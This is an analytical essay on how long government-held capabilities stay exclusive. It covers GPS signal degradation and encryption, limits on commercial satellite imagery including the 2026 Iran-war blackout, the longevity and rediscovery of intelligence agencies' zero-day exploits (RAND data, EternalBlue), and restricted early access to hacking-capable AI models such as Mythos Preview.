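Clinton ended the degradation of the civilian signal after the first review. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) said that the United States had shown it could deny GPS region by region, and that, according to threat assessments, the change would have "minimal impact on national security". The degradation stopped at midnight Washington time at the end of 1 May 2000. The government's talking points give the time as midnight Greenwich time, but *Data From the First Week*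 shows the errors falling away at about 04:05 Greenwich time on 2 May. At a station in Kentucky, the circle containing 95 per cent of positions shrank from 45 metres to 6.3.

Porteous and Kaplan give several other reasons for the Pentagon's consent. American forces still had tens of thousands of civilian receivers in 1994, so the degradation was hurting them too. The civilian market was also growing fast. A forecast for the Council put sales of receivers and systems from 1994 to 2004 at $42 billion with the restriction and $64 billion without it. The Pentagon also wanted money for a new military signal when defence budgets were flat or falling. Under a 1997 agreement, the Transportation Department would fund a second civilian signal while the Pentagon investigated an "enhanced, exclusive military capability". The civilian code would not begin broadcasting on its new frequency until the military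 improvement was working.

The ability to jam GPS regionally was probably the decisive reason the government stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000. The military's dependence on civilian receivers was most obvious in the Gulf War, yet the government restored the errors within months of the ceasefire. The new signal did not exist in 2000, when officials thought the first modernised satellite would most likely launch in 2003, but the armed forces had already demonstrated regional jamming.

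Officials said they never intended to use Selective Availability again, but the satellites still had the feature, and the Air Force planned to build it into the next generation. An advisory board objected that this caused international mistrust, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Ditch Selective Degradation*. In September 2007 the government decided to buy the new satellites without the feature.

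Selective Availability was switched off for good ten years and one month after it was first used, and it was on for about nine years and three months of that time. The Air Force declared GPS fully operational only in July 1995, so the finished system had a degraded civilian signal for less than five years.

### The encrypted codes

The encryption of the military signal has lasted much longer. The civilian code repeats every thousandth of a second and has only about a thousand possible alignments, so a receiver can try them all almost instantly. The military P code repeats once a week and has about 6 trillion possible alignments. The Pentagon encrypts it as P(Y), which only receivers with the right key can use. The encryption also protects against spoofing, in which an enemy broadcasts a false GPS signal, because the enemy cannot imitate a code it does not know.

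Porteous and Kaplan think Selective Availability was useful while it lasted, but argue that it was bound to decay because it gave everyone the signal and only degraded it in predictable ways. They contrast this with encryption, which withheld the signal itself, and apply the same distinction to restrictions on AI models. The contrast is sound, although surveyors recovered some of the encrypted signal's benefit with "codeless" receivers, which compare the signal on its two frequencies without reading it. The Council noted that encryption made such work more expensive and limited its performance, but still recommended keeping encryption. It forced enemies to rely on the civilian code, which American forces could jam on one frequency while using P(Y) on the other.

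Jamming the civilian signal still risked jamming the military P(Y) code, which shared its frequency. The newer M code puts most of its power on either side of the civilian signal, so a jammer can block the centre of the band and leave the military signal usable. Getting the new code into service has been slow and expensive. The ground control system designed to manage it had cost $6.3 billion when the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026.

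Both military codes remain restricted. They matter less for accuracy than P(Y) did in the 1990s, because ordinary civilian receivers are now accurate to within a few metres. Their main advantage is their resistance to deliberate interference.

### Rival systems

Other governments worried more about who controlled the error than about its size. McGee reported that some feared heavy reliance on GPS might eventually give the United States a form of control over them. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a joint summary by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council, warned that the degradation was adding to talk of alternatives.

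The Soviet Union launched the first satellites for its own system, GLONASS, in 1982, so Selective Availability, which began in 1990, cannot have prompted it. The Soviet Union wanted its own military navigation system for the same reasons as the United States. But the GLONASS civilian signal was not degraded, so by 1995, with 19 satellites working, it offered civilian users roughly the accuracy that the United States was withholding from them on GPS. Russia then struggled to pay for replacement satellites, and the number in service fell.

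The link is clearest in Europe. Weeden writes that Europeans explored both an international system and a share in running GPS, and that the United States blocked both. In 1999 they set up their own programme, Galileo, partly for sovereignty and partly to support their space industry. The Council had hoped that ending the degradation might forestall such rivals. The United States ended it in 2000, but Galileo went ahead because the American military still controlled the GPS signal. Washington's attempts to dissuade the Europeans only strengthened their support for Galileo.

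Galileo's planners proposed to put their protected government signal on the same frequencies as the M code, so that the United States could not jam one without jamming the other. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary wrote to European defence ministers asking them to help change the plan. Several agreed with him but had no say over Galileo. In 2004 the Europeans agreed to move the signal, and both sides agreed to make their civilian services work together.

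China launched its first BeiDou satellites late in 2000, after the degradation had ended. China might have to face American forces, so it had good reason not to depend on a signal they could jam or switch off, even if it was accurate in peacetime. By July 2024 an official US advisory board was warning that Galileo and BeiDou offered more advanced services than GPS and better protection against jamming and spoofing.

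## High-resolution satellite imagery, 1960 to the present

The Soviet Union followed the United States into satellite photography in 1962, and for about 25 years the two governments had nearly all the detailed pictures of the Earth from space. Private customers were about 12 years behind the spy satellites for the coarsest useful pictures and 51 years behind for some of the sharpest. The US government limited the detail of the pictures American companies could sell, but usually relaxed the limits once foreign sellers offered nearly as much detail as they allowed. In 2026 it also asked companies to withhold pictures of the war with Iran, and at least one large company agreed.

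### What a given resolution shows

A digital satellite image is a grid of pixels, and sellers usually describe its resolution by the width of ground that one pixel covers. Anything much smaller than that width blends into its surroundings.

| Width of one pixel | A 40-metre airliner | A car | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | Half a pixel long | Invisible | Lakes, forests, large fields, the outline of a city |
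| 10 m | 4 pixels long | Invisible | Runways, main roads, large ships and factories |
| 1 m | 40 pixels long | About 8 pixels in all | Houses, single vehicles, the type of a large aircraft |
| 30 cm | 133 pixels long | About 90 pixels in all | Cars as distinct from lorries, road markings, a hole in a roof |

Even at 30 centimetres, a person seen from above is only a dot.

The early spy satellites used film, which has no pixels. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, measured the sharpness of their images by how far apart two objects had to be to appear separate. *Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (McDonald and Widlake, 2012), a history from the NRO's research centre, calls this the ground resolved distance. Separating two objects takes about two pixels, so film with a ground resolved distance of 2 metres is roughly as sharp as a digital picture with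 1-metre pixels. Comparisons of secret and commercial satellites often ignore this factor of two.

### The secret satellites

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, took its first picture on 18 August 1960, on the programme's fourteenth launch. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane three and a half months earlier. The satellite dropped its film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air. The NRO's *Corona Facts* gives a resolution of about 8 metres at first and 2 metres by the end of the programme in 1972.

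The next satellite, Gambit, was much sharper. The smallest detail that a film camera can record on the ground is roughly

d = H / (f × R),

where H is the satellite's altitude, f is the focal length of the lens and R is the number of lines the film can separate in a given length. Gambit's first camera had a focal length of 1.96 metres, and its film could separate 85 lines per millimetre. From 148 kilometres up, that gives 148,000 / (1.96 × 85,000), or about 0.9 metres. This matches the figure of about 3 feet in an NRO fact sheet that Spaceflight Now reported, although McDonald and Widlake credit the best missions with 2 feet. Gambit's second flight, in September 1963, achieved 2.5 feet (76 centimetres).

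The formula also shows that engineers could improve the pictures by flying lower, using a longer lens or using better film, and they did all three. The version of Gambit that flew from 1966 had a focal length more than twice as long, and on one mission it came down to about 117 kilometres. It last flew in 1984, but in 2012 the NRO still considered its best resolution too sensitive to reveal.

Nobody could see a film satellite's pictures until the capsule carrying the film came down. KH-11, which entered service in late 1976, sent its pictures to the ground electronically. Someone at the Pentagon could see a picture of Moscow within an hour or so, according to *KH-7 GAMBIT-1 / KH-8 GAMBIT-3 / KH-9 HEXAGON*, a discussion thread on declassified satellites.

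The Soviet Union learned about the KH-11 satellite quickly, when William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold it a manual for $3,000 in 1978. By most accounts, Soviet planners had not realised that KH-11 took pictures, because it never dropped any film, and so had not hidden things from it. A government that knows when a satellite will pass overhead can make it less useful with simple precautions. India prepared its nuclear tests of May 1998 without American analysts noticing, partly because its engineers worked at night and put their equipment back in the same place by morning.

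The two superpowers had accepted each other's satellites by 1972, when they signed treaties limiting nuclear arms. Each side was to check the other's compliance with "national technical means", which meant chiefly satellites that the United States would not publicly admit to having. *Fighting Proliferation*, a book from the mid-1990s, dates the end of the superpowers' duopoly to the 1980s and says that early in that decade no other country had a meaningful ability to take satellite pictures. But China had recovered film from its own satellite in 1975. The duopoly therefore lasted about 13 years if China's satellite counts, or 24 if it ended with the first French one in 1986.

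### When the public caught up

Landsat, a scientific satellite that NASA launched in 1972, took the first satellite pictures available to anyone. France launched SPOT in 1986 to sell pictures commercially. The Soviet Union, short of hard currency, began selling some of its spy-quality film in 1987, and Russia offered 2-metre pictures in 1992. Space Imaging was the first American company to match these sellers. Its IKONOS satellite reached orbit in September 1999 and supplied 1-metre pictures.

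| Pixel size | American spy satellites had matched it by | First pictures on open sale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 1960 (Corona) | 1972 (Landsat) | 12 years |
| 10 m | 1960 (Corona) | 1986 (SPOT) | 26 years |
| 2 m | 1963 (Corona and Gambit) | 1992 (Russian film) | About 29 years |
| 1 m | 1963 (Gambit) | About 2000 (IKONOS) | About 36 years |
| 40 cm | 1963 (Gambit) | 2014 (DigitalGlobe) | About 51 years |

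The factor of two between film and pixels explains the last two rows. McDonald and Widlake describe Gambit's pictures as comparable to those of IKONOS, which implies a gap of 36 years. They also say Gambit flew nearly 50 years before the public could regularly get high-quality pictures from space. Strictly converted, the 76 centimetres that Gambit achieved in 1963 equals a pixel of about 38 centimetres, which no private customer could buy until 2014. The figure of about 50 years therefore better reflects what Gambit could do. The forty years mentioned earlier count from the first, coarser Corona film.

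The gap was longer for sharper images because spy satellites improved so fast at first. They went from Corona's first film to Gambit's in three years. Sellers of imagery to the public took 28 years to make a similar improvement, from SPOT in 1986 to 2014. American agencies had a large budget and one overriding target, while a company needed customers, an affordable launch and, in the United States, government permission.

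### How the American limits moved

The US government allowed sharper civilian satellite imagery in steps. A classified policy under President Carter limited American civilian satellites to a resolution of 10 metres. The limit cost no sales until SPOT began offering 10-metre pictures and the Soviet Union began offering sharper ones. President Reagan dropped it in 1988. The White House's *National Space Policy* then called for American commercial systems "competitive with, or superior to" foreign ones.

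The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 made it easier for companies to get a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (2002) credits the success of SPOT with pushing Congress to promote an American industry. In March 1994 President Clinton issued directive PDD-23, which opened the way to satellites with a resolution of 1 metre or better. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994) said this would let American firms compete in a world market worth nearly $400 million, which it expected to exceed $2 billion by the turn of the century.

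Under PDD-23, the government would look favourably on a satellite if something similar was already available, or planned, on the world market, according to the White House fact sheet *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*. Foreign competition was only part of the explanation, because 1-metre imagery was twice as sharp as anything the Russians were selling. The end of the Cold War had also cut government orders, and The IT Law Wiki describes the directive as partly an attempt to use foreign demand to keep American satellite makers in business.

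NOAA licensed satellites with 50-centimetre resolution in 2000, and that was still the limit for private customers in 2011. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, took pictures at 41-centimetre resolution, but its owner had to blur them to 50 centimetres for everyone except the government and approved customers. The Pentagon had once degraded the civilian GPS signal in a similar way. By 2012 the European company Airbus was also selling pictures with 50-centimetre pixels. In June 2014 the Commerce Department let the American company DigitalGlobe sell 40-centimetre pictures immediately, and 25-centimetre pictures starting six months after its next satellite began operating.

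The Kyl–Bingaman amendment of 1996 barred NOAA from licensing pictures of Israel more detailed than those commercially available from other sources. NOAA interpreted this as a limit of 2 metres and kept it until June 2020, although Airbus had been selling pictures much sharper than 2 metres for about eight years. NOAA then changed the limit to 40 centimetres. Competition had removed the justification for the old limit, and the law practically required NOAA to follow foreign competitors, but the agency still took most of a decade to do so.

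NOAA's licensing rule of 2020 applied the comparison with foreign sellers to every new satellite, dividing them into three tiers:

- Satellites whose pictures are much the same as those on sale from foreign sources face almost no conditions.
- If only other American companies can supply similar pictures, the government may order the operator to limit its work in a crisis.
- A satellite with a capability that nobody else offers may face extra conditions, but these expire after a year unless the government extends them, normally up to a maximum of three years.

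The restriction therefore keeps moving to higher resolutions, covering whatever imagery the public cannot yet get elsewhere. Companies that release AI models in tiers could use the same test.

### Shutter control

The government also kept a power known as *shutter control*, which lets the Commerce Secretary order a licensed company to stop collecting or selling pictures of a particular area when national security or foreign policy requires it. News organisations objected that such an order would amount to censorship, and the Congressional Research Service expected a court challenge if the government ever used the power.

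When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to all of Space Imaging's pictures of the war zone. It paid about $1.9 million a month and kept the rights for two months. Space Imaging's IKONOS was then the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at 1-metre resolution. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* reported that some legal experts thought the Pentagon had sidestepped its own regulations.

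The purchase worked as well as it did because there was only one seller. It still left a gap because the Israeli-built EROS A1 was photographing the war at a resolution of 1.5 to 3 metres, and no American contract covered it. *Fighting Proliferation* had already listed nine foreign operators that would have satellites in orbit by the late 1990s, none of them subject to American licences. It also pointed out that shutter control would do little against an enemy who gathered pictures long before a crisis.

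The White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003) replaced PDD-23 and directed agencies to make much greater use of commercial imagery. As the agencies bought more, the companies came to depend on them, which gave the government a different kind of influence over the industry.

### The war with Iran in 2026

American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than two hundred satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, and its customers usually see the pictures within hours. On 6 March it imposed a 96-hour delay on new pictures of the Gulf states. A few days later it extended the delay to two weeks and included Iran. On 4 April it began withholding pictures indefinitely, which Shakil (2026) reported the US government had requested.

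CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) gives the fullest account. Planet told customers by email that the government had asked all suppliers to withhold pictures voluntarily. Vantor, the other large American company, also restricted access, but said it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request. I would not try to settle which description is right, and it may not matter much, because both companies sell heavily to the government. As of May, Washington had never formally used shutter control. Unlike a voluntary request, an order would have had to satisfy the 2020 rule, which limits restrictions to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

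SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet restored the missing pictures in early July, after nearly four months. The United States resumed its attacks on 7 July. In November the companies were restricting pictures of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The New York Times. By then, the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the companies with government contracts.

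The stated aim was to stop Iran from using the pictures to find American forces. A short delay plausibly helps, because ships and mobile launchers soon move. Sam Lair, a weapons proliferation researcher, told CJR that two weeks was enough to solve the targeting problem and that he could not see what an indefinite hold added. The hold did even less to protect fixed targets such as barracks, since Iran could use older pictures.

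Iran also had other suppliers. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's pictures, but several news organisations reported that Iran was getting pictures from China and targeting data from Russia. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran. In December, Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, said of the later restrictions that China could easily provide pictures of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

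Journalists and aid organisations were easier to exclude. They could buy a sharp picture from Airbus for a few hundred dollars, but no single seller replaced Planet's daily coverage, which they had used to discover events as well as check them. Early in the war, news organisations had used commercial pictures to show that an American strike had probably hit an Iranian school, killing 175 people. Some of the people CJR interviewed suspected that such embarrassment motivated the blackout. That is a guess, but the restrictions clearly affected the public more than they affected Iran.

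Washington did secure a restriction on one foreign source. On 26 May it asked the European Union to delay the free pictures from the Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites (Council of the European Union, 2026), and in July the EU agreed to a 24-hour delay for pictures of part of the Gulf. The pictures were valuable in 2026 because they were recent, although Sentinel-2's, with pixels at best 10 metres wide, were no sharper than those SPOT sold in 1986.

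Gulf governments had their own reason to dislike the blackout because Iranian missiles were landing on their territory. The United Arab Emirates already had five radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution, which entered full operation in June. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, argues that buying such satellites mostly replaces one dependence with another. The Emirati satellites came from a partnership with Iceye, a Finnish company, and Finland is subject to EU export rules.

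### What governments still had to themselves

Governments probably still have the sharpest optical pictures. On 30 August 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and outside analysts estimated its resolution at about 10 centimetres. The best pictures on sale at the time had pixels of about 30 centimetres.

Physics makes that lead expensive to remove. Light spreads slightly as it passes through a telescope, so even a perfect one cannot separate details closer together than about

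d = 1.22 × λH / D,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, H is the altitude and D is the width of the mirror. For green light, a 2.4-metre mirror at 300 kilometres could resolve about 8 centimetres. (The NRO gave NASA two surplus telescopes of that size in 2012, though it has not published the size of KH-11's mirror.) DigitalGlobe's WorldView-3, with a 1.1-metre mirror at 617 kilometres, could manage only about 34. A company that wants to match the government has to pay for a bigger mirror or fly lower, where the thin air drags a satellite down sooner. The law is no longer the main obstacle, since NOAA licensed an American start-up, Albedo, to sell 10-centimetre pictures in 2021.

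Radar satellites do not need a large mirror. They combine echoes collected along their path to imitate an aerial far longer than the satellite, and they work at night and through cloud. In November 2026 Iceye announced a satellite designed for a resolution of 11 centimetres (Jewett, 2026, *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*). However, radar pictures look very different from photographs and take training to read.

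Skilled analysis was also once nearly exclusive to governments. In the 1970s, American interpreters searched Hexagon's wide-area film for anything new, then had a Gambit satellite photograph it in detail. They could also compare what they saw with intercepted messages and reports from spies, which outsiders still cannot do. But outsiders have become good at interpreting satellite pictures. In May 2026, during the blackout, The Washington Post checked 109 of 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian media against Sentinel-2 imagery. Also using older Planet pictures, its reporters found 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

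Governments' clearest remaining advantage is control over timing. An intelligence agency can photograph a target with its own satellite and see the image within the hour, without asking a company or waiting behind other customers. The Post, by contrast, published its count in the tenth week of the war.

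## Secret software flaws held by intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a widely used program can use it to break into other people's computers until someone else finds the flaw and the program's maker fixes it. In the best public data, outsiders took about seven years on average to find such a flaw, but found a quarter of them within about 18 months. The data ends in 2016, before AI models could search for flaws. By November 2026, researchers had recorded twice as many new flaws that year as in all of 2025, and AI had probably found most of them.

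### Zero-days and "nobody but us"

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker has released no fix for, usually because the maker does not know about it. The name refers to how many days the maker has known. An *exploit* is code that uses one or more flaws to break in. Most attackers don't need zero-days, because many people are slow to install updates. Agencies want them for targets who keep their software up to date.

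Agencies face a dilemma because their own side uses the same software as their targets. In the Second World War, the Germans used one cipher machine and the Americans another, so breaking the German machine did not put American messages at risk. Buchanan points out in *Nobody But Us* that a foreign military may now run Windows, as much of the US government does. If the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw, it protects Americans but loses a way into foreign computers.

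The NSA tries to keep only the weaknesses that "nobody but us" can use, an approach it calls NOBUS. Its former director Michael Hayden cited a weakness in encryption that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit, so a rival could know about it and still be unable to use it.

An agency's exclusive hold on an ordinary software flaw is much less secure, because exploiting the flaw takes skill but no special machinery. The agency is relying on nobody else finding it. American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret, with several agencies weighing the intelligence they would gain against the risk to everyone else. To do this well, they need to know how long such flaws stay secret and how often other people find them.

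### The RAND study

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits from a private research group, which they called BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products.

An exploit "died" when someone outside BUSBY published or fixed a flaw it relied on. By March 2016, 75 exploits had died and 66 were still secret. Another 21 no longer worked on current versions because programmers had rewritten the code, apparently without noticing the flaw. Thirteen were for products nobody maintained any longer, BUSBY had published eight itself, and the status of 24 was unclear.

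Ablon and Bogart estimated that exploits stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. They used 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or had been discovered by outsiders. A quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, half lasted 5.1 years or less, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

About half of the 127 exploits were still secret when the study ended, so they are censored cases, like the patent secrecy orders still in force. Survival analysis includes them by counting the time each exploit was under observation.

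Suppose researchers follow five exploits. Outsiders find one after one year and another after three. A third is still secret when the study ends but is only two years old, and the last two are still secret after five years. Four of the five survive the first discovery. By the third year the two-year-old exploit has dropped out of view, so three remain, and two of them survive the second discovery. The estimated chance of lasting more than three years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 per cent. In general,

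S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …,

with one term for each time up to t at which outsiders made a discovery. Here d is the number of exploits they found at that time, and n is the number still secret and under observation just before it.

Ablon and Bogart read the quartiles off this curve, but they could not get the average from it because the curve never fell to zero. To estimate the average, they assumed that the risk of discovery stays constant over an exploit's life. The average is then the total time observed divided by the number of discoveries, which in the example is (1 + 3 + 2 + 5 + 5) / 2 = 8 years. The assumption fits BUSBY's exploits fairly well. With an average of 6.9 years, it predicts that half will die within 4.8 years, close to the observed 5.1. It also predicts that a quarter will die within 2.0 years, but the observed figure was 1.5, so new exploits were at somewhat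 greater risk than the assumption implies.

The study's best-known rediscovery figure is that outsiders found 5.76 per cent of the stockpile in a typical year. This is hard to reconcile with an average life of 6.9 years, which implies a loss of about 13.5 per cent a year if the risk is constant. A rate of 5.76 per cent would imply an average life of almost 17 years.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the exploits were counted. The 5.76 per cent is the median of yearly figures that varied widely, and the stockpile includes exploits of unclear status and those that a rewrite had disabled. The survival analysis leaves out both groups, so it may slightly overstate the risk. The true rate for BUSBY's working exploits probably lies between the two figures.

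### What one group's records can show

Ablon and Bogart warn that their results apply only to similar collections, since another group might search different software by different methods. BUSBY also removed 20 to 30 exploits, mostly from the later years, that it considered too sensitive to share. Many were presumably still secret, so leaving them out may have shortened the estimated average lifetime.

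A bigger problem is that the study measures when the public learned of a flaw. If a Chinese or Russian agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the study still counted the exploit as secret. The 6.9-year figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on exclusive use than an estimate of it. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's flaws with a rival's stockpile but could not get one.

An exploit can also stop working while it is still secret. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that changes to the code ended more of their exploits than rediscovery did. Customers did not seem to expect seven years, and one team said they were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months.

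Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, operating systems, and open and closed source code, and found no statistically significant differences in how long exploits lasted. The sample was small, so some differences may exist, but an official judging which flaws "nobody but us" would find had little evidence to go on.

### Higher rediscovery rates

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two different parties reported the same serious flaw to a program's maker.

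| Software | Serious flaws in the sample | Flaws that more than one party reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android phones, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL encryption library, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The first version of the paper gave a range of 15 to 20 per cent, as reported in The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier soon acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) that they had mistakenly counted some duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing system alone, or from one person reporting the same flaw more than once.

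Even the corrected rates are about two to four times RAND's 5.76 per cent, except for OpenSSL. Differences between the samples explain much of this gap. Somebody had already found and reported every flaw in Herr and colleagues' sample, while BUSBY's collection included many that no outsider ever reported. People hunting for rewards also tend to search the same popular programs with similar tools, whereas BUSBY was looking for flaws that would work in an operation.

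The studies also define rediscovery differently. Ablon and Bogart counted it only when the public found a flaw that a private group already had, while Herr and colleagues counted any flaw found by two independent parties, such as Google's own testers and an outsider.

However, the true rates of rediscovery in these programs were probably higher than Herr and colleagues measured. They could see a second report of a flaw only if it arrived before the fix became public, because afterwards people had little reason to send one. Records were also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

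Neither study gives the rate for flaws that governments hold, and Herr and colleagues acknowledge this about their own. Google recorded 287 serious Android flaws in 2016. Other people would also have found about 17 of them at a rate of 6 per cent, or 63 at 21.9 per cent. The studies differ less if one uses the 13.5 per cent implied by RAND's figure for the average life of a flaw, which falls within Herr and colleagues' range for the browsers and Android.

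### EternalBlue

The NSA kept EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, for more than five years. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) quotes a Washington Post report that people who used the exploit were amazed by its power and worried about the damage it could do if it got out. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft. The exact date the NSA began using it is not public, but five years of use would mean early 2012 at the latest.

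At least one rival had some of the NSA's related tools before the public did. Symantec's *Buckeye* traces a hacking group's use of a variant of one such tool to 31 March 2016, in an attack on a target in Hong Kong. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) links the group to China. The group did not use EternalBlue itself but had its own exploit, which relied partly on a Windows flaw that two other NSA exploits also used.

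Nobody outside the group knows how it got the tool. Symantec thinks the group may have reconstructed the tool from network traffic recorded during an NSA attack. If so, the NSA gave the secret away by using it, much as the RAF did when it flew the magnetron over Germany. The group also used a second Windows flaw, which Microsoft did not fix until March 2019, almost three years after the Hong Kong attack.

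In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft once it learned that EternalBlue might be among them, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix and 28 days after the leak, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine. Many of its victims had not installed the fix.

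Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of exploits to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison is fair about the danger, but a stolen exploit is harder to notice than a stolen missile because the thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

EternalBlue stayed secret for about as long as the median exploit in the RAND study, but it was exposed by theft rather than rediscovery. None of the researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed they had lost an exploit through a leak or a customer's use of it, though they could easily have been wrong because they did not know what their customers did with the exploits.

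### Searching with AI

Both studies cover a period when people did most of the searching for flaws. They had automatic tools, such as programs that feed software junk data until it crashes, but skilled researchers still had to study much of the code by hand. How long a flaw stays secret depends on how hard other people look for it. In the constant-risk model, doubling the yearly risk of discovery halves the average time a flaw stays secret.

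The number of recorded flaws rose sharply in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports two counts of that year's entries in CVE, the main public catalogue. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, so the daily rate was about 2.3 times as high. Most of the growth came during the year, with Google's monthly totals rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026).

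Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what his firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching. The firm credits only 442 of the year's entries by 9 November, about 0.5 per cent, to Anthropic, whose vetted users were searching with Mythos Preview. Most of the increase therefore came from other researchers and companies, many using their own AI tools.

If the risk of a secret flaw being found had risen as much as the number of recorded flaws, the average life of 6.9 years that RAND estimated would fall to about three. This is only an illustration, because the number of recorded flaws also grows when people write more software or report more minor flaws, and the flaws agencies keep may be harder to find than most. Nobody has published a study like RAND's for the period since people began using AI to search for flaws.

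Agencies' flaws may also be at greater risk of discovery. One researcher advised exploit developers to look in the "most annoying" parts of a program, where reward hunters were less likely to go. AI models do not get bored, so difficult code is probably a worse hiding place than it was in 2016.

A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, that AI has so far done more to help people find flaws than to help them attack. But Google counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers had exploited in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. Its analysts attribute the increase mainly to rapid attacks on flaws that software makers have already fixed, and think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what the fix changed. Windows users had almost two months to install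 the update before the WannaCry attack, and may have less time to install such updates now.

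## Vetted-first access to AI models in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. It gave about 50 organisations access. Nine weeks later it released a successor to the public, with safeguards that blocked this kind of work. By October an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply to have some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic has never given the public unrestricted use of a model in this class, but since late August anyone has been able to download a Chinese model that is nearly as good at hacking.

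### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) that the company had its first models of this class in February. Many of its partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access too. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

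The company published a few examples of flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found a way to combine several flaws to take complete control of a machine.

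AI companies had restricted releases before. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 because it worried about disinformation. OpenAI said the delay would give people time to assess the model. Glasswing gave its users the more specific job of repairing their software before attackers got a similar model.

### A rival within weeks

On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of customers in its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

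On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model before Mythos Preview had completed the attack. A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5.5 did better on some shorter hacking puzzles.

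OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later compared less favourably with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that some of the early tests used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90 per cent confidence intervals, 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months, overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the April version also completed a second AISI simulation that every other model had failed every time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

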